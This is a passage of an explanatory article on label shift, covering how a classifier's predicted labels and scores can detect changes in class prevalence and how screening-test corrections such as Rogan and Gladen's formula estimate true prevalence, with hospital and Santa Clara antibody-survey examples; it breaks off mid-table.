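# Detecting and estimating label shift from a classifier's own outputs

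## What is label shift, and what can a model's outputs say about it?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between the data used to build a classifier and the data it now runs on, while the cases within each class look the same as before. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as scans into ill and healthy. It produces an output for every case, even though the true class often becomes known late or never. Researchers in epidemiology, statistics and machine learning have developed ways to use these outputs to detect, measure and adjust for a change in the mix of classes.

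*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with an imagined clinic. In August the clinic trains a model to predict pneumonia from the previous year's chest X-rays, and 0.1% of the patients in that set have the disease. The model flags roughly 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in one week of January. The model has not changed, so the incoming X-rays must differ from the earlier ones. But the new patients have no diagnoses yet, and the clinic cannot tell from the 5% alone whether pneumonia has become more common, or by how much.

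Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a model built when pneumonia was rare should tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases. Arithmetic supports them if the model catches the same share of pneumonia cases in January as in August, and wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients. Suppose it catches 80% of cases. To flag 0.1% of patients in August, when 0.1% were ill, it must have raised as many false alarms as it missed cases, or about one false alarm per 5,000 healthy patients. With the same two rates in January, it would flag only about 4% of patients if 5% were ill, so more than 5% would have to be ill for it to flag 5%. Most of this subject concerns when it is reasonable to assume that both rates stay the same.

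Something similar happened in American hospitals in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, the daily number of inpatients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634, and those who remained were sicker on average. If the number of daily alerts had stayed at 953, the fall in inpatients would have raised the share flagged to only 14%, but alerts also rose to 1,363. Perhaps more patients had sepsis, or perhaps COVID-19 patients without it resembled sepsis cases closely enough to trigger alerts. The study did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so its counts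 cannot distinguish between these explanations. The University of Michigan paused the alerts that April after nurses reported too many of them.

### One classifier, two hospitals

For example, a hospital builds a disease classifier and checks it on 1,000 patients with known diagnoses. These labelled cases are the *source data*. Of these patients, 100 are ill, so the *prevalence* of the disease (the share of cases that belong to the class) is 10%. Machine-learning papers call this the class prior. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 ill patients, so its *sensitivity* is 0.80. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its *specificity* is 0.90. The other 90 healthy patients are false alarms.

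A second hospital, where 20% of patients are ill, then adopts the classifier. The staff do not know this percentage. The hospital's unlabelled patients are the *target data*. If sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the first hospital, 1,000 patients at each hospital divide as follows.

| | Source: ill | Source: healthy | Source: all | Target: ill | Target: healthy | Target: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
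| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each half of the table, without its totals, is a *confusion matrix*: a count of how often each true class receives each predicted label. The positive rate, the share of patients whom the classifier flags, adds the true alarms to the false ones:

source: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.08 + 0.09 = 17%

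target: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.16 + 0.08 = 24%

Illness has doubled, but the positive rate has risen by only seven percentage points, because a hospital with more ill patients has fewer healthy ones to produce false alarms. The positive rate is above the prevalence at both hospitals because false alarms outnumber missed cases, by 90 to 20 at the first and 80 to 40 at the second. At the pneumonia clinic in January, the positive rate was below the prevalence. Without the error rates, then, nobody can tell whether a positive rate is above or below the true prevalence. The second hospital knows only the totals in the last column, 240 patients flagged and 760 not.

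The *posterior* is the probability of a class given the input. Given only that a patient was flagged, the posterior probability of illness is 80/170, or 47%, at the first hospital and 160/240, or 67%, at the second, even though the classifier is the same.

A flag is a *hard output*, a single predicted label. Most modern classifiers also give a *soft output*, the full vector of class scores. Neural networks usually produce it with softmax, a function that makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. A patient who scores 0.70 for ill and 0.30 for healthy would get the hard output "ill". *Calibration* means that the scores match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of all source patients who score 0.70 for illness are ill. With more than two classes, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the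 strict definition, *canonical* calibration, which applies to the whole vector at once. Among cases that receive the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, exactly 70% must belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third.

A classifier's calibration depends on the population. If a classifier gave every flagged patient a score of 0.47, those scores would be right at the first hospital and far too low at the second, even though the software was working correctly. None of this requires looking inside the classifier. Researchers call a fixed classifier a *black-box predictor* when they use only its outputs, and the second hospital could treat an outside vendor's product this way.

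### What a rise from 17% to 24% could mean

Suppose the second hospital knows how the classifier performed on the source data and sees that the classifier flags 24% of the hospital's patients. How many of all its patients are ill?

Under *label shift* the answer is 200 in 1,000. Label shift means that the prevalences p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Here x is the input (the scan and whatever else the classifier receives) and y is the true class. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier's sensitivity and specificity then carry over from source to target. The classifier's prediction depends on the patient's true class only through x, so if ill patients produce the same distribution of scans as before, it flags the same share of them, and likewise for healthy patients. At those rates, the classifier flags 24% of patients only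 if the prevalence is 20%.

In *covariate shift*, the better-known alternative, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the chance of each class given the input, stays the same. In the simplest version, the flag is the entire input, so 47% of flagged patients are still ill, as are 2.4% of the others (20 of 830). That gives 113 ill patients among the 240 flagged and 18 among the 760 others, or about 131 in 1,000.

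Both assumptions could also fail. For example, 10% of patients may be ill, as before, while the second hospital's scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious. The classifier then flags 80 of the 100 ill patients and 160 of the 900 healthy ones, so its specificity drops to 0.82. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term "conditional shift" for changes in how a class looks, and lists scanners among the causes.

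Each of these scenarios produces exactly 240 flagged patients, but the chance that a flagged patient is ill is 67% under label shift, 47% under covariate shift and 33% with the bad scanner. The hospital should therefore revise its probabilities upwards under label shift, leave them alone under covariate shift, and call an engineer if the scanner is bad. Garg and colleagues describe the general problem as underspecified, because several assumptions can fit the same observations yet recommend different actions. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without assumptions about what the two populations share.

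Data from more patients would make the 24% more precise, but it would not help us choose between the assumptions. Examining the scans themselves would not help either, because covariate shift allows the inputs to change in any way, so no number of unlabelled scans can rule it out. The reason to prefer one assumption over another has to come from outside the data.

### Diseases cause symptoms

For label shift that reason is usually causal, and in medicine it predates machine learning. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, proposed using Bayes' rule to compute the probability of a disease from its symptoms, by combining the disease's prevalence with the chance that it produces those symptoms. As Fieschi and Gouvernet recount the argument in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, how often an illness produces given symptoms is the kind of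 information found in a medical textbook. The prior probabilities depend on place, time, season and the sort of patients a doctor attracts, so each practitioner has to estimate them and keep updating them if necessary.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, applied the same idea to a dispute over whether a classifier's error rates survive a change in class proportions. They argued that it depends on whether the inputs cause the class or the class causes the inputs. Whether a golfer plays today depends on the weather and his other commitments, so the inputs cause the class. If he starts to play more often, the weather or his commitments must have changed, and there is little reason to expect the old error rates to hold. An infection, by contrast, causes the fever and the cough, so the class causes the inputs. An epidemic increases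 the number of infected people, but "barring a mutation of the organism" each of them should show the usual symptoms. Similarly, as a factory's heating elements age, its production line turns out more fluorescent tubes with a badly coated surface, but the bad tubes look the same as before.

The principle behind these examples received its general form from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism which turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs. If one of the two changes, that is no reason to expect the other to change with it. What follows for a classifier depends on which of the two it predicts:

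- Predicting an effect from its cause, as when a program predicts from a genome sequence how a cell will splice it, leaves p(y|x) as the mechanism. The sequences differ from species to species while the splicing machinery may stay much the same, and that is covariate shift.
- Predicting a cause from its effect, which they call *anticausal* prediction, leaves p(x|y) as the mechanism. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces a movement of the hand and then an image. A change in how often people write 7s does not alter what their 7s look like, and that is label shift.

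In the anticausal case, the posterior p(y|x) changes with the prevalence, since by Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x|y) times p(y). Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A coughing patient is much more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak than in normal times, but anyone who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* calls anticausal problems ubiquitous in machine learning, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) revisits the observation that many classifiers use effects to predict a cause.

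The causal argument gives a reason to expect p(x|y) to stay fixed, but it doesn't guarantee it. For example, an unobserved factor that influences both the disease and the scan violates the assumptions of both label shift and covariate shift. The direction of causation can also be unclear. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats a change in prevalence as a feature of anticausal tasks, while *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses the prediction of labels from medical images as its example of a causal task. The disagreement is partly about what a label is. If the label comes from a biopsy, it records a disease that shaped the image. If a radiologist assigned it after reading the image, then the image caused the label, and a change in reading habits will change p(y|x). The direction is unclear even in the pneumonia clinic example, because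 the labels record a physician's diagnosis, which may well have been based on the X-ray.

### Detecting, estimating, correcting

Granting label shift, the second hospital has three separate jobs, and both Lipton and colleagues and Garg and colleagues keep them apart.

Detecting label shift means determining whether the mix of classes has changed at all. If a hospital expects a classifier to flag 17% of patients and it flags 24%, that is persuasive evidence of a change in a sample of 1,000 patients. In a sample of 50, the same rates would mean 12 flags instead of the expected eight or nine, which is weak evidence.

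Estimating label shift means working out the new prevalence of each class. Researchers often express the result as *importance weights*, each class's target prevalence divided by its source prevalence. In the example, the weight is 0.20/0.10 = 2 for illness and 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89 for health. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two families of methods as dominant, one based on the confusion matrix and one on expectation-maximisation, an iterative search for the prevalences that make the observed scores most likely.

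Correction uses the estimate either to revise each patient's probability (from 47% to 67% for a flagged patient) or to retrain the classifier with each source case given its class's weight.

A hospital may not need all three steps. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts without estimating anything. If a reliable survey already supplies the local prevalence, only the correction remains, and it reduces to the old problem of changing a base rate. A hospital that does all three by default and corrects every week will sometimes adjust a sound classifier to noise, because an estimate from a finite sample almost never comes out at exactly "no change". Where prevalence changes only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues advise correcting only after a test indicates that a shift probably occurred.

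## Can predicted labels and scores alone show that the data have changed?

A test for label shift needs nothing but the classifier's outputs. Lipton and colleagues call their version *black-box shift detection*, or BBSD. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on source cases that were not in its training data, and store the outputs.
2. Run the same classifier, unaltered, on the target cases, and collect those outputs too.
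3. Compare the two sets with a *two-sample test*, which measures how surprising their difference would be if both came from the same population.

The source cases must be ones the classifier did not train on, because most classifiers give more extreme scores to their training cases. Comparing against those scores could show a difference even if the patients had not changed.

The test produces a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between two samples from the same population. The hospital raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen *significance level*, usually 5%. At that level, 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed will cause a false alarm, and the false alarms add up if the hospital repeats the test every week. The *power* of the test is the chance of an alarm when the data have changed.

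*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, lists BBSD among several monitors that work from outputs without labels. It distinguishes methods like BBSD, which use the whole vector of scores, from methods that reduce each vector to one number, such as its highest score.

### Three ways to compare the outputs

For hard outputs the usual choice is Pearson's chi-square test. It compares the observed number of cases with each predicted label, O, with the number E that one would expect if both samples had the same proportions:

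X² = sum of (O − E)² / E

In the running example, the classifier flags 170 of 1,000 source patients and 240 of 1,000 target patients. The pooled rate is 20.5%, so the expected counts E are 205 flagged and 795 not flagged in each sample, and each of the four observed counts differs from its expected count by 35. X² is then 2 × 35²/205 + 2 × 35²/795, or about 15.0. With two classes, X² exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons when the data have not changed. A value of 15.0 has a p-value of about 0.0001.

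Predicted labels discard a lot of information. If a new scanner raised many healthy patients' illness scores from 0.1 to 0.4, none would cross a threshold of 0.5, so the chi-square test would not detect the change. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the scores themselves. For every possible value, it computes the share of each sample that scores at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

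A classifier with ten classes has ten scores, so testing each one gives ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the hospital would raise an alarm only if the smallest of the ten p-values were below 0.005. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the scores depend on one another, and softmax scores always do, because they add up to 1. The correction does reduce the tests' power somewhat. With only two classes, each score determines the other, so a single test is enough.

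A multivariate test compares whole score vectors at once, and can therefore respond to a change in how the scores combine. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that gives each pair of vectors a similarity near 1 if they are close and near 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between the two

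If both samples come from one population, the measured difference between them is close to zero. A permutation test gets a p-value by pooling the cases, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original samples.

A more general test can be less sensitive. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted the ages in a census dataset by up to 20 years. MMD with default settings almost never raised an alarm, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised one on up to 90% of the affected days. Singh ran these tests on the input features of one dataset, not on a classifier's outputs. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with a large drop in false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables give the same false-alarm counts with and without it, so I would not rely on that claim. Anyone already willing to assume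 label shift can also use a likelihood-ratio test on the full scores.

### When changed outputs mean changed prevalences

BBSD compares outputs, but the hospital wants to know about prevalences. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift one changes if and only if the other does, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes the proof takes one line. Let π be the prevalence of the disease. Label shift keeps the sensitivity at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at 0.10, so

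positive rate = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π

The positive rate rises linearly with prevalence, with a slope of 0.70, so two different prevalences can never give the same positive rate. The slope equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. A classifier that flagged 17% of both the ill and the healthy would have a slope of zero and would flag 17% of patients at any prevalence.

With more than two classes, let p be the list of source prevalences and q the list of target prevalences. Let C be the matrix with one column for each true class, giving the share of that class's cases that receive each predicted label. Under label shift, C is the same in both datasets, so the predicted labels have proportions Cp in the source data and Cq in the target data.

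- If q = p, then Cq = Cp, so the outputs do not change.
- If Cq = Cp, then C(q − p) = 0. An invertible matrix turns only the zero vector into zero, so q = p.

C is invertible if no column is a weighted combination of the others, that is, if no class's pattern of predictions matches that of a mixture of other classes. Lipton and colleagues consider this typical of working classifiers, and the hospital can check it on its source data. The source data must also contain every class that occurs in the target data, because C has no column for any missing class.

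A classifier that never predicts some rare class fails the condition, because the row for that label contains only zeros. Average softmax scores can then replace the counts. Even if the rare class never gets the highest score, its score may average 0.05 among its own cases and 0.01 among the rest, and that difference can be enough to make the matrix invertible.

Lipton and colleagues also give a weaker result that does not assume label shift. A fixed classifier computes its output from the input alone, so if the distribution of outputs changes, the distribution of inputs must have changed too, whatever the cause. But the inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs, because a classifier gives the same output to many different inputs.

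From an alarm, the second hospital can therefore conclude that its scans differ from the source scans, but not why. A doubled prevalence, a covariate shift or a bad scanner could each produce the 240 flagged patients, and so the same X² of 15.0.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, and removed a fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets. They then trained a small neural network and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

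With no 5s removed, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the false-alarm rate matches the significance level. With half removed, BBSD had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves and came close to an "oracle" that compared the true labels, which nobody could do in practice. With 80% removed, the test was much more powerful when the network had been trained for five passes through the data instead of one.

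This setting was favourable because the shift was a pure label shift by construction and the sample was large. Few hospitals can wait for 20,000 cases. Rabanser and colleagues set a harder task, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotated or enlarged images, adversarial changes and the removal of cases from one class. They varied the strength of most shifts and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran each detector on 10 to 10,000 target images at a 5% significance level.

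Besides BBSD they tested raw pixels, several ways of compressing the images, and a *domain classifier*, which they trained to tell source images from target images. This table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected:

| What the test compares | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
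| Softmax scores | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Predicted labels | Chi-square | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier's guesses | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax scores did best overall, which surprised the researchers because most of these shifts were not label shifts. Predicted labels alone did much worse, so a hospital should use the scores if it can get them from its vendor.

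The averages hide large differences between shifts. When the target data contained only the class "0" and about half the images were also distorted, 20 images were enough to detect the shift every time. But when Rabanser and colleagues only removed images from one class, the one pure label shift on their list, softmax BBSD detected it in 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Some of those runs removed only a tenth of one of the ten classes, which lowers that class's share of the data by about one percentage point. Softmax BBSD was therefore weakest on some of the label shifts, which its theory concerns, because those shifts were small.

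Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this benchmark in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. Their results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests were within three to five percentage points of the original figures on average. They did not check BBSD.

### How many cases does it take?

The running example shows why small shifts are so hard to detect. Suppose the prevalence rises from 10% to 15%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% significance level. For two samples of equal size, in which the shares to be compared are a and b, each sample needs about

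n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

cases. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

With true diagnoses, a is 0.10 and b is 0.15, which gives about 680 patients per sample. With predicted labels, the positive rate rises only from 17% to 20.5%, because the slope of 0.70 shrinks the five-point difference to 3.5 points. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 1,950 patients per sample, nearly three times as many. Most of the increase comes from the smaller difference, which is squared in the formula, and the rest comes from the greater variance of a rate closer to 50%.

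A hospital that scans 100 patients a day would have to wait almost three weeks. If its source sample were so large that the 17% was practically exact, about 950 target patients would be enough. With a better classifier, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the two-sample figure would fall to about 1,050. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise reports that, in simulations where a class rose from 50% to 52%, the strength of the signal in unlabelled inputs depended on how many there were and how closely they correlated with the label.

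Full scores can reduce these numbers, but not to a handful of patients. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, gave BBSD and other detectors only 10, 20 or 50 target cases, from datasets where classifiers are known to lose accuracy. They set the significance level at 10%. BBSD had these detection rates:

| Target data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
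|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 7% | 5% | 12% |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are no better than chance, since a test that didn't use the data would also raise an alarm 10% of the time. The images did contain a usable signal, because Detectron, a method that trains new models to disagree with the classifier on the target cases, detected the change 83% of the time from 50 images. However, Detectron requires the original training data and further training for each check, while BBSD requires only stored outputs.

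### Prevalence doubles and the positive rate stays at 17%

Suppose now that the prevalence at the second hospital doubles to 20%, but many of the new patients have a form of the disease that looks different on a scan. Sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.45, and specificity stays at 0.90. The positive rate is

0.45 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.09 + 0.08 = 17%

which is exactly the source rate. Out of 1,000 patients the classifier still flags 170, but it now misses 110 ill patients instead of 20. No amount of data would help a test on the predicted labels, because their distribution has not changed.

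This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that sensitivity stays fixed. Other combinations of prevalence and sensitivity would also leave the positive rate unchanged. With specificity at 0.90, the positive rate is 17% whenever sensitivity equals 0.10 + 0.07/π, where π is the prevalence, so a prevalence of 35% and a sensitivity of 0.30 would give the same rate. Softmax scores might reveal the change if the unusual patients received scores that were rare before, but changes in the scores can also cancel out, though less easily.

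Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that, for any method that compresses the inputs, one can construct changes in the data that it misses, but speculated that such changes would be exceedingly unlikely unless someone caused them on purpose. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) found in *Failing Conceptually* that ordinary changes can also be missed. They trained a classifier to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts in simple images, then changed the sizes or positions of the shapes. Tests on the predicted labels missed these changes at every sample size up to 10,000. Tests on the softmax scores detected them only in some cases, and only with large samples. Simpler compression methods that were not tied to a particular task did better on the changes in position. The researchers attribute this to the classifier keeping little more than what it needs for its own task.

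Monitoring only a classifier's outputs can avoid false alarms caused by irrelevant columns. Pullu and colleagues monitored a table of 137.5 million rows at the online retailer Trendyol. Their column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm at every point, with or without drift, because some columns resembled ID numbers. If a classifier ignored those columns, changes in them would not affect its outputs.

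No method can detect a change in p(y|x) alone without labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between work interference and treatment in a simulated population, while leaving the input distribution unchanged. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell substantially, but the p-values of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests stayed well above 0.05 at every step. If the input distribution does not change, the distribution of a fixed classifier's outputs cannot change either, so BBSD would have missed the change too.

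### A small p-value does not measure harm

In the two versions of the second hospital, the predicted labels reveal only the change that reduces accuracy less. Under label shift, the positive rate rises to 24% and the p-value is 0.0001, but accuracy falls only from 89% to 88%. In the version with the unusual form of the disease, accuracy falls to 81% and the classifier misses more than half of the ill patients, yet the predicted labels give no reason for alarm.

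A p-value also depends on sample size. With a million patients in each sample, a rise in the positive rate from 17.0% to 17.2% has a p-value of about 0.0002, nearly the same as the rise to 24% with 1,000 patients in each. Under label shift, the smaller rise would mean that prevalence had gone from 10% to 10.3%, a change that few hospitals would act on.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real images as well. With COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides, they used half of the viewing angles as source data and the other half as target data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. They even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, supposedly a random split. This shift arose because the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and the p-value for the 6s was 2.7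 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 14 datasets with a newer kind of classifier for tabular data, which takes in labelled examples and new cases together and needs no retraining. They used batches of 128 cases and a 5% false-alarm rate, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaged over the datasets, softmax BBSD raised an alarm for 88% of the batches with harmful shifts and 53% of those with harmless ones.

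So an alarm carries some information about harm, but results on individual datasets show how limited that information is. On Adult Income, a census dataset, BBSD raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points. On a set of bank marketing records, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the alarm rate was 98%. On a set of online comments, accuracy fell more, by 7.4 points, but the alarm rate was only 61%.

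The method the researchers designed to track harm did better overall, but it also raised an alarm for almost every batch of the bank records. They argue that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. Accuracy falls when the cases that the classifier gets wrong become more common, but a monitor without labels responds to changes among all cases, including those the classifier gets right.

A few true labels settle the question. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target data. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 cases in the sample. Even a random check would help at the second hospital, where the disease takes an unusual form. Full diagnoses of 100 patients whom the classifier had not flagged would find about 13 who were ill, compared with two or three at the first hospital.

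## How is true prevalence recovered from an imperfect test's positive rate?

If the second hospital assumes label shift, it can calculate the new prevalence from its positive rate. Epidemiologists worked out how to do this for screening tests, which produce false positives and false negatives just as classifiers do.

Let r be the positive rate, π the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the positive rate, 0.10 + 0.70π, becomes

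r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

and solving for π gives

π = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

At the second hospital this is (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%. Subtracting 0.10 removes the share of patients the classifier would flag if everyone were healthy. Dividing by 0.70 is necessary because replacing a healthy patient with an ill one adds only 0.70 flags on average. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, is also the slope that made small shifts hard to detect.

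The formula is usually named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of prevalence. They also argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it flags ill people more often than healthy ones, which means J must be above zero. If J = 0, the formula divides by zero. With more than two classes, one inverts the confusion matrix instead of dividing by J.

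### How uncertain is the 20%?

The formula combines three measured rates, and each has a sampling error. Its derivatives give the effect of a small error in each one:

- Overstating the positive rate by one point raises the estimate by 1/J, or 1.43 points.
- Overstating the specificity by one point raises it by (1 − π)/J, or 1.14 points.
- Overstating the sensitivity by one point lowers it by π/J, or 0.29 points.

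If the three rates come from independent samples, the variance of the estimate is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its effect:

Var(π) ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of target patients, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of healthy and ill patients used to measure specificity and sensitivity. Rogan and Gladen had already proposed this variance estimate, according to *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021).

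Suppose the second hospital has 500 target patients. If it knew both error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, and the standard error would be √(0.24 × 0.76/500) / 0.70, or 2.7 percentage points. If the specificity came from 200 healthy patients and the sensitivity from 100 ill ones, the standard error would be 3.8 points. The three terms contribute as follows:

| Measured rate | Sample | Term in the brackets | Share of variance |
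|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | 500 target patients | 0.000365 | 51% |
| Specificity | 200 healthy patients | 0.000288 | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 100 ill patients | 0.000064 | 9% |

Error in the measured specificity affects the prevalence estimate much more than error in the sensitivity here, even though specificity was measured on twice as many patients. Four in five target patients are healthy, and a wrong specificity miscounts the false positives among all of them, while a wrong sensitivity affects only the one in five who are ill. At a high prevalence, sensitivity would matter more.

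With 500 target patients, the positive rate is the largest source of error, but also the easiest to reduce. With 5,000, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and specificity becomes the largest source. Adding more target patients cannot bring the standard error below 2.7 points, because the uncertainty about the test's two error rates remains. A hospital that can obtain 300 diagnoses to measure these rates should use about 225 on healthy patients and 75 on ill ones.

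The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. In this example the raw positive rate of 24% is four points too high, but its standard error is only 1.9 points. Its typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and noise) is therefore 4.4 points, not much worse than the corrected estimate's 3.8. If the true prevalence were one third, the raw rate would also be one third, because false alarms and missed cases would cancel, and the correction would only add noise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which also found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. The hospital can't know in advance that the raw rate will be more accurate, since that depends on the prevalence it is trying to find.

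### Estimates below 0 or above 1

If the classifier flags 45 of 500 patients, the positive rate is 9% and the formula gives (0.09 − 0.10) / 0.70 = −1.4%. Any positive rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative estimate, and any above the sensitivity gives an estimate over 100%. The notes to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, describe such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. These results are a good reason to check both figures, but they can also occur by chance alone. At a true prevalence of 1%, about 30% of samples of 500 would give a negative estimate even if the assumed sensitivity and specificity were exactly right.

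The usual remedy is truncation, which replaces negative estimates with 0 and those above 1 with 1. This keeps each estimate in the possible range but biases the average, because it shrinks errors on one side only. In the example with a true prevalence of 1%, truncated estimates would average about 1.4%. A hospital that wants to average its weekly estimates should do so before truncating.

A confidence interval is more informative than a truncated point estimate. Lang and Reiczigel's method, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), builds on the variance formula but first adds one or two imaginary positive results, and the same number of negative ones, to each sample. It then truncates the interval at 0 and 1. With separate samples of 500 target patients, 200 healthy people and 100 ill people, the 95% interval runs from 12.3% to 27.6%.

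The imaginary results matter when a test looks perfect. Without them, if all 30 healthy patients in a sample test negative, the variance formula treats specificity as known to be 100%. A bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies, has the same problem because every resample contains only negatives. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) warns that simple bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when sensitivity or specificity is close to 1. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) builds its intervals from exact binomial intervals for all three rates, using a technique called melding.

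Bayesian methods avoid impossible prevalence estimates. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treat prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns between 0 and 1. Their model gives each combination a prior probability, then reweights it by how well it predicts the survey results and the test's validation data. This produces a range of plausible prevalences that can include zero but no negative values. The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the priors, which can greatly affect the estimate when there is little validation data.

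### Fifty positive tests in Santa Clara

This problem became a public controversy in April 2020, when Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues published *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*. They had tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements for antibodies to the new coronavirus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. They weighted the sample to match the county's mix of sex, ethnicity and zip codes, which raised the rate to 2.8%, and then corrected for the test's errors. They estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

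The validation data for specificity were 401 blood samples from before the pandemic, 399 of which tested negative. That gives a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%. The next table corrects the unweighted positive rate of 1.5% using several specificities in that interval and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | False positives if none of the 3,330 had been infected | Corrected prevalence |
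|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
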